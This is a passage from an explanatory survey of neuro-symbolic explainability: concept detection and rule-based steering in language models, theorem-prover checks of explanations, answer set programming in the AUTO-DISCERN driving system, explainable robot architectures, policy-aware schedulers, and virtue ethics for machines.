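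The researchers selected neurons whose activation rose or fell with the network's confidence, so these neurons are more likely to matter to the output. But a correlation with confidence does not show that a neuron, or the texture it responds to, influenced the decision. Dalal and colleagues propose to test for such influence by changing or removing the feature in the image.

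## Logical rules over concepts found inside a language model

The studies of hidden neurons produce labels, but no engine reasons from them. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) adds that step for language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The system detects concepts inside the model, applies logical rules to them and uses the conclusions to influence what the model writes.

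### Splitting activations into features

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the study, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number makes a poor symbol because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so each concept is a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap.

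Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to separate these patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard form. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f typically sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

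‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the entries in z, which pushes most entries to zero. Each entry in z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction, the pattern it adds to x̂ when active. The autoencoder for Llama has about 262,000 features. They have no names because the training uses no labels.

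### From features to conclusions

Helff and colleagues first build a dictionary of concepts. Each concept has a name, a way to compute a score from the features, and a threshold. To find the features for "bridge", the program takes text with the tokens about bridges labelled. It computes each feature's average on those tokens and subtracts its average on all the others. The simplest score is the value of the feature with the largest difference, and a more robust one is a weighted sum of several features. For a concept that depends on context, such as hate speech, the program can learn a small decision tree, which might require a slur but exclude educational text. For each concept, the program sets the threshold that best separates the labelled tokens from the rest.

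When the model reads new text, the program scores every concept at every token and treats a concept as active if its score exceeds the threshold. It can also average the scores over a passage, which helps with concepts such as sarcasm that no single word expresses. The engine then applies rules that the user has written with "and", "or", "not" and "if". In a procedure called forward chaining, it adds each conclusion to the list of active concepts and applies the rules again until they yield nothing new.

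The following example simplifies one from the study and uses invented numbers. The text is "We crossed the bridge in San Francisco at dawn", and the user's rule is that "bridge" and "San Francisco" together imply "Golden Gate Bridge". Both concepts exceed their thresholds, so the engine draws the conclusion, even if the autoencoder has no feature for that particular bridge:

```
Golden Gate Bridge      (user's rule)
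├─ Bridge               (score 2.3, threshold 1.4)
└─ San Francisco        (score 1.9, threshold 1.2)
```

The program can now steer the model towards the conclusion by changing its activations h to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

where d is the direction for the concept and α sets the strength. With α = 0.4, the added pattern is 40% as long as h itself. Steering towards a concept requires a direction for it, which the program can build from several features if no single one fits.

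The rule also applies to a sentence about the bridge from San Francisco to Oakland, which is the Bay Bridge. The engine would detect both concepts correctly and make a valid deduction, but its conclusion would be false.

### Results on reasoning puzzles

Helff and colleagues tested the system on three sets of puzzles. In PrOntoQA, which uses made-up words ("Each zumpus is a wumpus"), the system has to decide whether a statement is true or false, which takes one, three or five steps of deduction. In Rail2Country, which they created, it has to name a country from a description of a train whose cars have the colours of that country's flag. One version names the colours, and the other uses comparisons such as "like a tomato". ProverQA is worded more naturally, and its answers can be true, false or uncertain.

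The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For "sampled reasoning", a version of the model trained to follow instructions wrote out its reasoning four times, and only its most common answer counted.

| Test | Llama 8B | Llama, sampled reasoning | Llama with engine | Gemma 9B | Gemma, sampled reasoning | Gemma with engine | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 1 step | 51.0 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
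| PrOntoQA, 3 steps | 50.8 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 47.5 | 76.8 | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| PrOntoQA, 5 steps | 50.3 | 70.5 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, named colours | 41.0 | 91.3 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 81.7 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, comparisons | 29.7 | 83.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 81.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 75.4 | 92.8 | 39.4 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| ProverQA, medium | 33.6 | 64.0 | 91.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 91.4 | 65.4 |
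| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 43.4 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 49.6 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

The engine greatly improved both small models, although Llama did better on Rail2Country with sampled reasoning. Sampling took Llama about 11 million tokens, compared with about 2,000 for the engine. All the comparison models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models are much stronger.

The comparison is also uneven because the other models had to work from the puzzle's text, while the engine received the same information as ready-made rules. On PrOntoQA, the language model only had to supply the concepts in the question, and the engine carried out the deduction, which explains why five-step deductions were no harder than one-step deductions. When Helff and colleagues gave the instruction-following models the rules in a structured format as a control, Llama still scored only about 50% on PrOntoQA, so the gain came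 from the engine applying the rules.

Steering was sensitive to its settings. Gemma's accuracy on one-step PrOntoQA questions was 93.6% at α = 0.4 but fell to 75.8% at 0.3 and 78.0% at 0.5. At 0.2 and 0.6 it was about 33%, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because the model often wrote something other than "True" or "False". Accuracy also fell from 93.6% with seven features per concept to 59.3% with five. These figures are inconsistent with the study's description of performance as stable across a broad range of settings.

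Rail2Country shows that errors can arise after detection. The program detected the named colours in every case, yet Llama gave the right country for only 74.7% of the trains. It was right for 5% of the Nigerian trains and none of the Austrian ones. For the Egyptian trains, accuracy fell from 100% without the engine to 35% with it.

In the published rules for this test, blue and white and red imply France, while red and white and blue imply the Netherlands. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, so both rules apply to both countries' trains. With named colours, the system was right for at least 90% of the trains from each country, so it must use the order in some way that the rules do not record. A proof tree built from these rules would not show why the answer was France.

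### The safety test

BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers sorted into 14 categories of harm. Helff and colleagues used about 3,700 examples to find features for each category in Llama and wrote rules such as "terrorism implies unsafe". They then tested how well the program recognised unsafe text in 3,000 new examples. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe texts flagged and the share of safe texts passed, so guessing gives 50%.

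| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline, best single autoencoder feature | 57.9% |
| Concepts from one feature, with a threshold | 73.4% |
| Concepts from several features | 79.2% |
| Concepts from decision trees | 83.0% |

The decision trees reached 94.7% for animal abuse but only 62.0% for misinformation. The improvement comes from better concept detectors, since the rules only relabel each category as unsafe. The baseline is also weak, and a conventional classifier trained on the same labelled examples would have been a stronger one. The test covered only detection, so it does not show that the system can stop a model from writing something harmful.

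### The model's reasoning and the engine's

The proof tree faithfully records what the added engine did, as MYCIN's displays did for its engine, but it does not describe the language model's own reasoning. Without the added engine, Llama scored close to chance on PrOntoQA, so it was evidently not carrying out these deductions by itself.

Only the concepts at the bottom of the tree come from the model, and the model might not use them. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that even a well-defined feature has a causal role only if later layers use it. A developer could check this with an erasure test, suppressing "San Francisco" in the activations and seeing whether the model's text changes.

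When the program steers the model, the engine's conclusion becomes one cause of the output. The tree explains why the program steered the model towards "Golden Gate Bridge", but not how the remaining layers turned that steering into words or why they sometimes produced a different answer. In the safety test, the engine's conclusion is the output, so the tree explains the whole decision from the detected concepts onwards.

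### Errors in concept detection

Indirect wording makes detection harder. In the Rail2Country puzzles that describe colours by comparison, the best single features detected none of the colours. The combined scores detected 93% of them with Llama and 91% with Gemma, but Gemma's detector recognised "like a banana" as yellow only 12% of the time.

A detector may also respond to words that accompany a concept rather than to the concept itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, a selection method much like the one in the dictionary. They inserted a few words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and data, this activated 45% to 90% of the supposed reasoning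 features. They examined some of the remaining features by having a language model write non-reasoning text that activated them or paraphrase real reasoning so that they stayed inactive, and none of these features passed every test. This finding is more worrying for abstract concepts such as hate speech than for concepts such as "red", which are easier to detect.

Autoencoders also may not find the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of two versions, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. On a real language model, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Zhang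 and Wang compared hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to the activations were harder to interpret and more often duplicates.

These results weaken the claim that the model itself computes with a named feature. A detector can still work, since it only needs features that respond reliably to bridges.

### Who writes the rules

The rules in these tests came from the puzzles, a list of flags and the categories of the safety data. In other uses, someone has to write them and foresee cases such as the Bay Bridge. The engine is purely deductive, so it can't handle a rule that only normally holds unless the user spells out each exception. Helff and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft rules for the user to check against evidence.

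*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations share such rules, as they already share rules for recognising cyberattacks. Its rule against phishing makes a model refuse if it is creating content that tells someone to click a link, grant access or give personal information. For each concept, the researchers collect hundreds of example sentences and train a classifier on the model's activations for them. They avoid sparse autoencoders partly because an autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that a safety rule needs. Whoever writes a rule can therefore choose a concept without first finding a feature for it, but someone must supply examples of the concept.

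### Checking written arguments with a theorem prover

Other systems check the text that a language model writes rather than its activations. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof in formal logic and accepts only valid steps. The system starts with a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows. A language model translates all three into logic, and the prover tries to derive the hypothesis. If the prover fails, the model uses the failed step to revise the explanation. The system also checks whether the translated statements contradict one another, because anything follows from a contradiction.

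In one example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that people are outside. The explanation adds that the two are at the park. The prover can't complete the proof without a statement that people at a park are outside, so the model has to add one.

Quan and colleagues used 100 examples from each of three collections and allowed up to ten rounds of revision. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the share of valid explanations rose from 41% to 95% for descriptions of everyday scenes. It rose from 17% to 90% and from 7% to 73% for two collections of science questions. An earlier version of the system had reached 69%, 38% and 31%, respectively.

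A proof shows that the hypothesis follows from the formal statements. The statements may still be false, and the translation may have changed their meaning, a risk that Quan and colleagues acknowledge. A proof also does not show how the model reached an answer or, in moral cases, whether its written reasons match its choices. Revision may make this harder to tell, since the model adds whatever the proof requires. In Helff and colleagues' system, the rules are at least fixed before the engine starts.

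### Choosing a logic for ethical arguments

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, extended this method in January 2026 so that the user can choose the logic. First-order logic, the usual choice, describes objects and their properties but has no built-in notion of obligation. It can't derive "you may submit the assignment" from "you must submit the assignment" unless someone adds a rule. A logic called KD includes that rule:

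Oφ → Pφ

Oφ means that φ is obligatory, and Pφ means that φ is permitted. Two further logics, DDLE and DDL_CJ, express conditional obligations. Such obligations include duties that arise when someone has violated another duty, such as a duty to apologise for breaking a promise. DDL_CJ also distinguishes what should ideally happen from what should happen now that the violation has occurred.

Farjami and colleagues tested the four logics on 103 arguments with GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, allowing up to three revisions. GPT-4o with KD did best, producing valid explanations for 80 of the arguments (77.67%). Only 47 of the 103 arguments concern bioethics, and the others cover areas such as common sense and classical logic, so this figure doesn't measure performance on ethics alone. Both models had trouble with first-order logic overall, although it worked best for common-sense arguments. The other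 three logics did better on bioethics, but DDLE and DDL_CJ led to more errors in the formal notation.

In one bioethical case, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the hypothesis is that one ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal is not autonomous, so only the reason to treat remains. The prover could validate an explanation only in DDL_CJ, which represented both reasons as conditional obligations. Even then, the language model had to add that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

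The language model, not the logic, supplied that added sentence, which settles the moral question. If the hypothesis had been that one should withhold the treatment, the model might have added that a refusal takes precedence even when the patient is confused, and the prover could have accepted that as well. Farjami and colleagues study only what explains a given verdict, not how such cases should be decided.

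## A driving program and a robot design that learn to see but decide by rules

A proof tree can record the decision itself if a neural network only identifies what is in a scene and a reasoning engine chooses the action. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) designed a driving program this way, with the aim of "simulating the mind of a human driver". They argue that people recognise things by matching patterns but decide what to do by deduction, so a car should use machine learning to see and explicit rules to decide. They also point out that a learner has to practise steering and braking but understands the scene without effort, while a machine steers and brakes easily but struggles to understand the scene.

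### Answer set programming

AUTO-DISCERN uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a typical rule looks like this:

```
p :- q, not r.
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". The statement p holds if q holds and there is no evidence that r holds.

An answer set is a set of statements that the rules support as a whole. To test a candidate set, one first removes every rule with a condition "not r" where r is in the set, then deletes the remaining "not" conditions, which the set satisfies. The candidate is an answer set if the statements that follow from the simplified rules are exactly those in the set.

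A program can have several answer sets. *Tutorial* (Gupta, Salazar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two rules: John teaches the database course if there is no evidence that Mary does, and Mary teaches it if there is no evidence that John does. One answer set has only John teaching the course, and another has only Mary teaching it.

The same notation can express default rules, which hold normally but give way to exceptions:

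```
flies(X)    :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).
```

Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies. If someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, the program withdraws this conclusion, whereas in ordinary deduction a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

In these rules, "not" is negation as failure, so the program accepts "not r" whenever it fails to prove r. The sign "-r" means that r is proven false. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank robbery in Dallas. "Not robbed" holds if nobody can prove that a suspect robbed the bank, and "-robbed" also holds if there is proof that the suspect was at Boston airport at the time.

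A programmer can use the two signs to make a default bolder or more cautious. Suppose that the second rule about birds becomes

```
abnormal(X) :- not -penguin(X).
```

Every bird now counts as abnormal unless there is proof that it is not a penguin. Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program no longer concludes that Tweety flies.

### How s(CASP) answers a question

Most answer set solvers begin by replacing each variable with every constant it could stand for, which can make a program enormous. They then compute whole answer sets, from which it is hard to recover the reason for any one statement. *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2018) introduced s(CASP), a system that instead works backwards from a question. It finds a rule whose conclusion matches the question, treats that rule's conditions as new questions, and continues until it reaches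 stored facts or can go no further.

The steps of a successful search form a proof tree. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, demonstrate this with a program that recommends eye treatments. The patient, Peter, is a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid to touch his eyes. Asked whether he should have a lens implant, s(CASP) produces a proof that runs roughly as follows:

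```
Peter should have a lens implant
├─ He needs a corrective lens
│  ├─ He is short-sighted                        (fact)
│  └─ No laser surgery
│     └─ He is short of money
│        ├─ He is a student                      (fact)
│        └─ No evidence that his parents are rich
├─ No glasses
│  └─ He cares about practicality
│     └─ He likes sports                         (fact)
└─ No contact lenses
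   └─ He is afraid to touch his eyes             (fact)
```

A doctor can see from the tree which treatments the program rejected and why. The line about Peter's parents has no fact beneath it because nobody recorded that they are rich, so the program treats Peter as short of money and rejects surgery. If the record is incomplete, the recommendation may be wrong even though every step is valid.

To prove a negative statement, s(CASP) automatically writes a second rule, called the dual, for each rule in the program. In AUTO-DISCERN, for example, three things exclude accelerating: the car is above the speed limit, the lane ahead is not clear, or the light is red. If a, b and c stand for these conditions, the dual follows from a law of logic:

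not (a or b or c) = (not a) and (not b) and (not c)

To show that nothing excludes accelerating, s(CASP) must therefore deal with all three conditions, and the proof tree lists them.

Working backwards also saves effort. In another example from Arias and colleagues, Bob either goes to the opera or stays home each day, and always stays home on Mondays. Queried about when Bob can go to the opera, s(CASP) returned one answer, any day except Monday. A conventional solver returned 64 answer sets, one for each combination of choices on the other six days.

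### From a scene to a lane change

AUTO-DISCERN combines its driving rules with facts about the current moment and a short-term intention from the navigation system, such as turning left. The facts cover the car's speed and lane, nearby objects and their predicted paths, and any signs and traffic lights. Each action has default rules for when to consider it and exceptions for when it would be unsafe or impossible. In simplified form, the rules for merging to the left are:

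```
select(change_left)    :- reason(change_left), not excluded(change_left).
reason(change_left)    :- intention(merge_left).
excluded(change_left)  :- not clear(left_lane).
clear(left_lane)       :- not occupied(left_lane).
```

Other rules give further reasons to change lane. One applies if there is an obstacle ahead that the car cannot drive over but can steer around, and another applies if the car needs to be in the leftmost lane.

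One of the test scenes shows a car that has to merge into a busy lane on its left. As long as the facts place a vehicle in that lane, the lane is not clear and the exception blocks the change. A separate rule applies the brakes if the car intends to merge left and the lane is not clear. Once the lane is empty, the exception no longer applies, and AUTO-DISCERN selects the lane change. Its printed justification amounts to this:

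```
Change lane to the left
├─ There is a reason to change lane
│  └─ The intention is to merge into the left lane
└─ No evidence that anything excludes the change
   └─ The left lane is clear
      └─ No evidence of an object in lane 2 within the stopping distance
```

The actual printout is harder to read because it uses internal names such as "neg_lane_clear". The published extract ends with a line about objects other than bicycles, bikes, cars and pedestrians, and does not show how the program handled those four kinds.

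### Tests on hand-labelled scenes

Kothawade and colleagues had catalogued 35 driving rules by 2021. They first tested the rules on invented scenes, such as one where vehicles surround the car and it should brake. They then used scenes from KITTI, a collection of real traffic recordings, and measured how long s(CASP) took to reach a decision on a laptop processor.

| Environment | Average time per frame | Slowest frame |
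|---|---|---|
| City | 413 ms | 873 ms |
| Road | 285 ms | 635 ms |
| Residential | 127 ms | 657 ms |
| Campus | 106 ms | 469 ms |

The researchers plan for one decision per second, with about half the time for analysing the image and half for reasoning. The average times fit this plan, but the slowest city frame would bring the total to almost 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres.

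Running times do not show whether the decisions were right. People had labelled the KITTI scenes by hand, so the tests did not expose the program to an image detector's mistakes. Kothawade and colleagues also report that AUTO-DISCERN decided correctly in every case they tried in which a machine-learning system had failed, but they do not say how many cases there were. The program did not drive a car on a road or in a simulator. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, call AUTO-DISCERN's evaluation ad hoc. Gopal Gupta is an author of both papers.

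### The claim that the system is "provably ethical"

Kothawade and colleagues describe AUTO-DISCERN as "provably ethical", but they neither define "ethical" nor give a proof. The rules they print are about traffic. Default rules can also represent moral reasons, but none of the printed rules covers a choice between two harms, such as hitting an animal or braking sharply in front of a truck.

s(CASP) can prove that an action follows from the rules and the facts. For example, AUTO-DISCERN will not choose to accelerate while its facts include a red light. This is an advantage over a network that makes the decision itself, because a developer can read the rules before the car drives and change them for a country with different conventions.

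However, the proof shows only that the program obeyed its rules, and the rules may be badly worded. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) applies the system to drones. In one of its examples, a place is unsafe if it is on fire and in a no-fly zone, and another rule discards every answer set that puts the drone in an unsafe place. Because a place must meet both conditions to count as unsafe, the program could send the drone to a burning building outside a no-fly zone and still prove that it had obeyed the rule.

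The AUTO-DISCERN abstract claims, more carefully, that decisions will always be correct if the rules and the inputs are correct, but a car's inputs in traffic are not guaranteed to be correct.

### When the detector misses a cyclist

Suppose that the car is about to merge left while a cyclist is riding in the left lane. This example is invented, but it follows the rules above. The outcome depends on whether the image detector reports the cyclist:

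| | Cyclist detected | Cyclist missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the left lane | It contains a bicycle | None |
| Is the left lane clear? | No | Yes, for lack of evidence to the contrary |
| Does the exception apply? | Yes | No |
| Action | Brake | Change lane |

If the detector misses the cyclist, AUTO-DISCERN makes a valid deduction and steers into the cyclist's path. The proof tree faithfully records the decision and is identical to the tree for an empty lane. A passenger who read it would learn that the program had no evidence of an obstacle, but not whether the detector was able to see one.

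After a crash, an investigator could still use the tree to see that the program had treated the lane as clear because a fact was missing, and would know to examine the detector rather than the rules.

A more cautious default would help in some cases. The programmer could require proof that the lane is empty:

```
clear(left_lane) :- -occupied(left_lane).
```

The car would then stay in its lane if the detector reported nothing. But the vision software would have to report empty space as well as objects, and it could be wrong about that too. The car would wait more often beside clear lanes. The cautious rule also does not help when a learned symbol has taken on the wrong meaning.

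### Checking the detector

Kothawade and colleagues acknowledge that image detectors make mistakes, and they propose to catch them with common sense and other sensors. In one of their examples, a piece of tape on a sign makes a detector read a speed limit of 35 as 85. Their rule uses the lower of the detector's reading and a reasonable speed for the surroundings. This can make the car drive too slowly, since it would still follow a limit of 85 misread as 35.

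Another example is a Tesla that failed to move right when its lane ended. The radar detected a barrier on the left, but the researchers think the vision software classified a reflection on the barrier as a lane marking. Under their rule, a car has a reason to move right if a sensor measures something dangerously close on its left, whatever the image shows. A similar rule could stop a car from moving left into a cyclist the detector missed, provided a sensor covered the cyclist's position. The paper does not test any of these checks on real sensor data.

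*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) describes a system that reasons about road users who disappear from view. The system tracks each object and predicts where it will be next. If no detection matches the prediction, the system looks for an event that explains why. The object may have left the field of view or gone behind something else, or the detector may have missed it. In one recording, a car passes behind a bus. The car's predicted outline overlaps with the bus, so the system infers that the bus is hiding the car and keeps the car in its records until it reappears. It could do the same for a cyclist behind a turning car, but not for a cyclist the detector had never found.

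Later work from Gupta's group uses rules to correct the detector rather than to drive the car. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describes it as an extension of AUTO-DISCERN. The rules infer what the detector has missed from the behaviour of other vehicles. If several vehicles change lanes at the same place and there is no intersection nearby, there is probably an obstacle ahead. If several vehicles are crossing an intersection in front of the car, the car's own light is probably red.

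Kimbrell and colleagues tested these rules on recordings from CARLA, a driving simulator. The rules improved the detection of red lights in all eight recordings of their main test, in one case from 25.7% to 81.3% of frames. But the other figures for that recording imply that the light was red in about 81% of frames, so a detector that always output "red" would have done as well. The rules were clearly useful in another recording, where the light was red in about 56% of frames and Kimbrell reports an improvement from 47.9% to 95.5%. The 2026 paper gives 85.5% instead, but its other figures are consistent with 95.5%.

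The test closest to the missed cyclist used animals on the road. The detector had not encountered animals in training and recognised none of them on its own. The rules ran only on frames where a separate measure of the detector's uncertainty was high. With the rules, the system recognised an animal in only 28.6% of the frames that contained one in the first town and 33.3% in the second, but it raised no false alarms.

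### Driverless cars since 2021

Kothawade and colleagues argued in 2021 that cars had not reached full automation, mainly because developers relied too heavily on machine learning. Full automation is Level 5 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, at which a car never needs a human driver. They noted that the driverless-car company Waymo had lowered its goal to Level 4, at which a car drives itself only in certain circumstances, such as within a fixed area. Kimbrell and colleagues repeated the argument in January 2026, when no Level 5 car was on the market yet.

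Driverless taxis have nevertheless become an everyday service in some cities. Waymo runs them in several, and the company has found in its own analyses that they have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This record suggests that Level 4 cars can be safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. It does not refute a claim about Level 5, because a car that has to drive anywhere will encounter more of the unusual scenes that Kothawade and colleagues expect learned systems to handle badly. The crash record also doesn't show how much of a car's decision-making is learned rather than governed by written rules, so it cannot settle whether machine learning was the obstacle. Unusual scenes would be difficult for a rule-based car too, because it would need a rule that covered the scene and a detector that recognised it.

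### A robot that explains itself from its records

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a similar division of labour for robots in places such as nuclear sites. Machine learning handles narrow tasks such as recognising objects in images, while a belief-desire-intention agent makes the main decisions. The agent's beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. People write its plans in advance, and the agent follows one that suits its beliefs until new information triggers a different one.

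A separate component, the Explainer, uses the robot's records to answer questions. It stores the sensor readings, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and the event that triggered each plan. To keep these records complete, all information passes through a central unit that contains both the agent and the Explainer. Other parts of the robot may communicate directly with each other only if the central unit receives the same information.

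Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate the design with a wheeled rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. As the rover travels from waypoint A to waypoint B, its sensors indicate an obstacle, so the agent switches to a plan for reaching waypoint C. If an operator asks why the rover went to C, the Explainer can look up the sensor reading, the belief and the change of plan. It could also show an image of the supposed obstacle, so the operator can check whether the belief was true.

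An inspector might also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The records contain no answer because the rover has never tried to go there. The Explainer therefore has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out. If X is too close to a drum of waste, the plan fails and the Explainer reports the reason. An inspector could use these dry runs to check safety rules before anyone connects the software to a real robot.

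The design also lets developers prove properties of the agent's program. Software called a model checker can examine every possible run of the program and confirm, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. The proof does not guarantee that this belief is true. If the location sensor is faulty, the agent may believe it has arrived while the rover is somewhere else, much as AUTO-DISCERN could treat an occupied lane as clear.

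The rover is a hypothetical example. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented the design, so there are no results on how well the Explainer works or whether operators find its answers useful.

### Explaining a choice by what the alternative would cost

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes an implemented method that resembles the dry run. The method explains the decisions of agents that follow policies, which are rules about what an agent may or must do. A policy can be strict or a default. For example, one policy might permit a self-driving car to drive through a green light in normal circumstances, and another might oblige it to stop if pedestrians are crossing.

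Their main example is a program that schedules nurses, written in answer set programming. It has 20 policies, most of which record the nurses' preferences. A schedule may violate a policy, but each violation adds a penalty, and the program looks for the schedule with the lowest total. The penalty for understaffing a shift is

5 + (nurses required − nurses scheduled)

A shift that needs three nurses but has only one therefore carries a penalty of 5 + (3 − 1) = 7 points. Other violations carry a penalty of 3 points each.

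The program explains a decision by computing what would have happened if it had decided otherwise. Suppose a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has 3 February off. The program adds a rule that she must not have that day off, calculates a new schedule and checks it for penalties. The new schedule violates Zelda's preference for Saturdays off, so the program gives this preference as the reason. Merhout and Inclezan chose this form of explanation because research on human explanation suggests that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else.

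The method is less reliable if the search is too long to finish. When a user asks why another nurse, Howard, does not have the day shift on 8 February, the solver has to check how the change would affect everyone else. Merhout and Inclezan stop it after five seconds without a new result and use the latest schedule it has found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, has to work a night shift against her preference. The explanation then states that "all possible schedules" would violate policies if Howard had the day shift, which the solver has not proved. If some schedule gives Howard the day shift and satisfies every policy, the original choice was arbitrary and the explanation is false. A note at the end mentions that other schedules may violate different policies, but not that one might violate none.

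Merhout and Inclezan also tried the method on a planning problem, but their survey used only the two explanations about nurses. For each explanation, nine of the 12 participants said it made sense straight away. Five wanted more information about Howard's case and three about Zelda's. The survey measured how well people understood the explanations, but a participant could understand the one about Howard perfectly without being able to tell whether it was true.

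## The virtuous machine: training an agent on its own explanations

The nurse scheduler and the driving program AUTO-DISCERN produce explanations for people to read. In 2020, Akrout and Steinbauer proposed that a machine should also learn from its own explanations and could become a moral agent by doing so. They started from the 2017 design and interpreted its reasoning engine as one that would "abstractly mimic how humans extract the critical features for decision making".

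The 2017 and 2020 papers differ over whether AI systems should do ethical reasoning. Doran and colleagues considered it fortunate that the systems left this to the user, because a person could then stop an unethical recommendation from taking effect. Akrout and Steinbauer acknowledge the danger of handing this reasoning to machines, but argue that nobody can stop AI from advancing, so developers should prepare it for ethical dilemmas.

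### Explicit moral agents

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor classifies machines by the role ethics plays in their actions. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about many kinds of situations and can resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult, also has features such as consciousness and free will.

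Akrout and Steinbauer describe early AI as an implicit moral agent, built for simple tasks in which every option was predictable. They want developers to build explicit agents now that AI controls things like cars. Moor also recommends aiming for explicit agents, since full ethical agents may never exist. He suggests judging them by their justifications as well as their decisions, because people often disagree about which decision is right.

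### Utilitarianism, rules and virtue

An explicit agent needs some account of what makes an action right. Akrout and Steinbauer argue for virtue ethics over two common choices, utilitarianism and deontology, which bases ethics on rules or duties. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) shows how the three differ. If someone needs help, a utilitarian will say that helping maximises well-being. A deontologist will say that it follows a moral rule, such as treating others as you would like them to treat you. A virtue ethicist will say that it is charitable or benevolent.

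A utilitarian machine would have to predict the consequences of each action for everyone affected and put a value on them. Berberich and Diepold (2018), who also favour virtue ethics, point out in *The Virtuous Machine* that a self-driving car can't spend an hour on this when a ball rolls into the street. They add that a service robot programmed to weigh everyone's needs equally would probably soon leave its wealthy owners for a disaster area, where it could do more good.

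Rules are quicker to apply but can demand too much or fail to cover a case. A law in Isaac Asimov's stories forbids robots from allowing a human to come to harm through inaction, and Moor notes that it might oblige them to roam the world preventing harm. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) describes a junction in Bucharest where cars from two lanes moved into a third and no traffic rule gave either lane priority.

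Virtue ethics starts from the character of the person who acts. It would not settle the Bucharest case by itself, and critics often complain that it offers no procedure for making decisions. Berberich and Diepold see its emphasis on experience as an advantage, because machine learning also works from experience. For example, a machine could learn to notice when a situation calls for moral action, such as offering a seat to an elderly woman who boards a full bus. They concede that a machine that learns this from data could hardly give reasons for its result. Akrout and Steinbauer propose to fill this gap by adding explanations.

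### Explanations in place of intentions

Akrout and Steinbauer value virtue ethics because it considers the intention behind an action. A shopkeeper who deals honestly only because he fears getting caught acts the same way as an honest shopkeeper but is not an honest person. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to attribute a virtue to someone based on observed actions without knowing their reasons.

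A network's output does not reveal an intention, and people disagree about whether networks have any. Akrout and Steinbauer propose that explanations can substitute for intentions. This has some appeal because an explanation such as "The car braked because a child might get hurt" connects an action to a purpose, as an intention does, and people can examine the connection.

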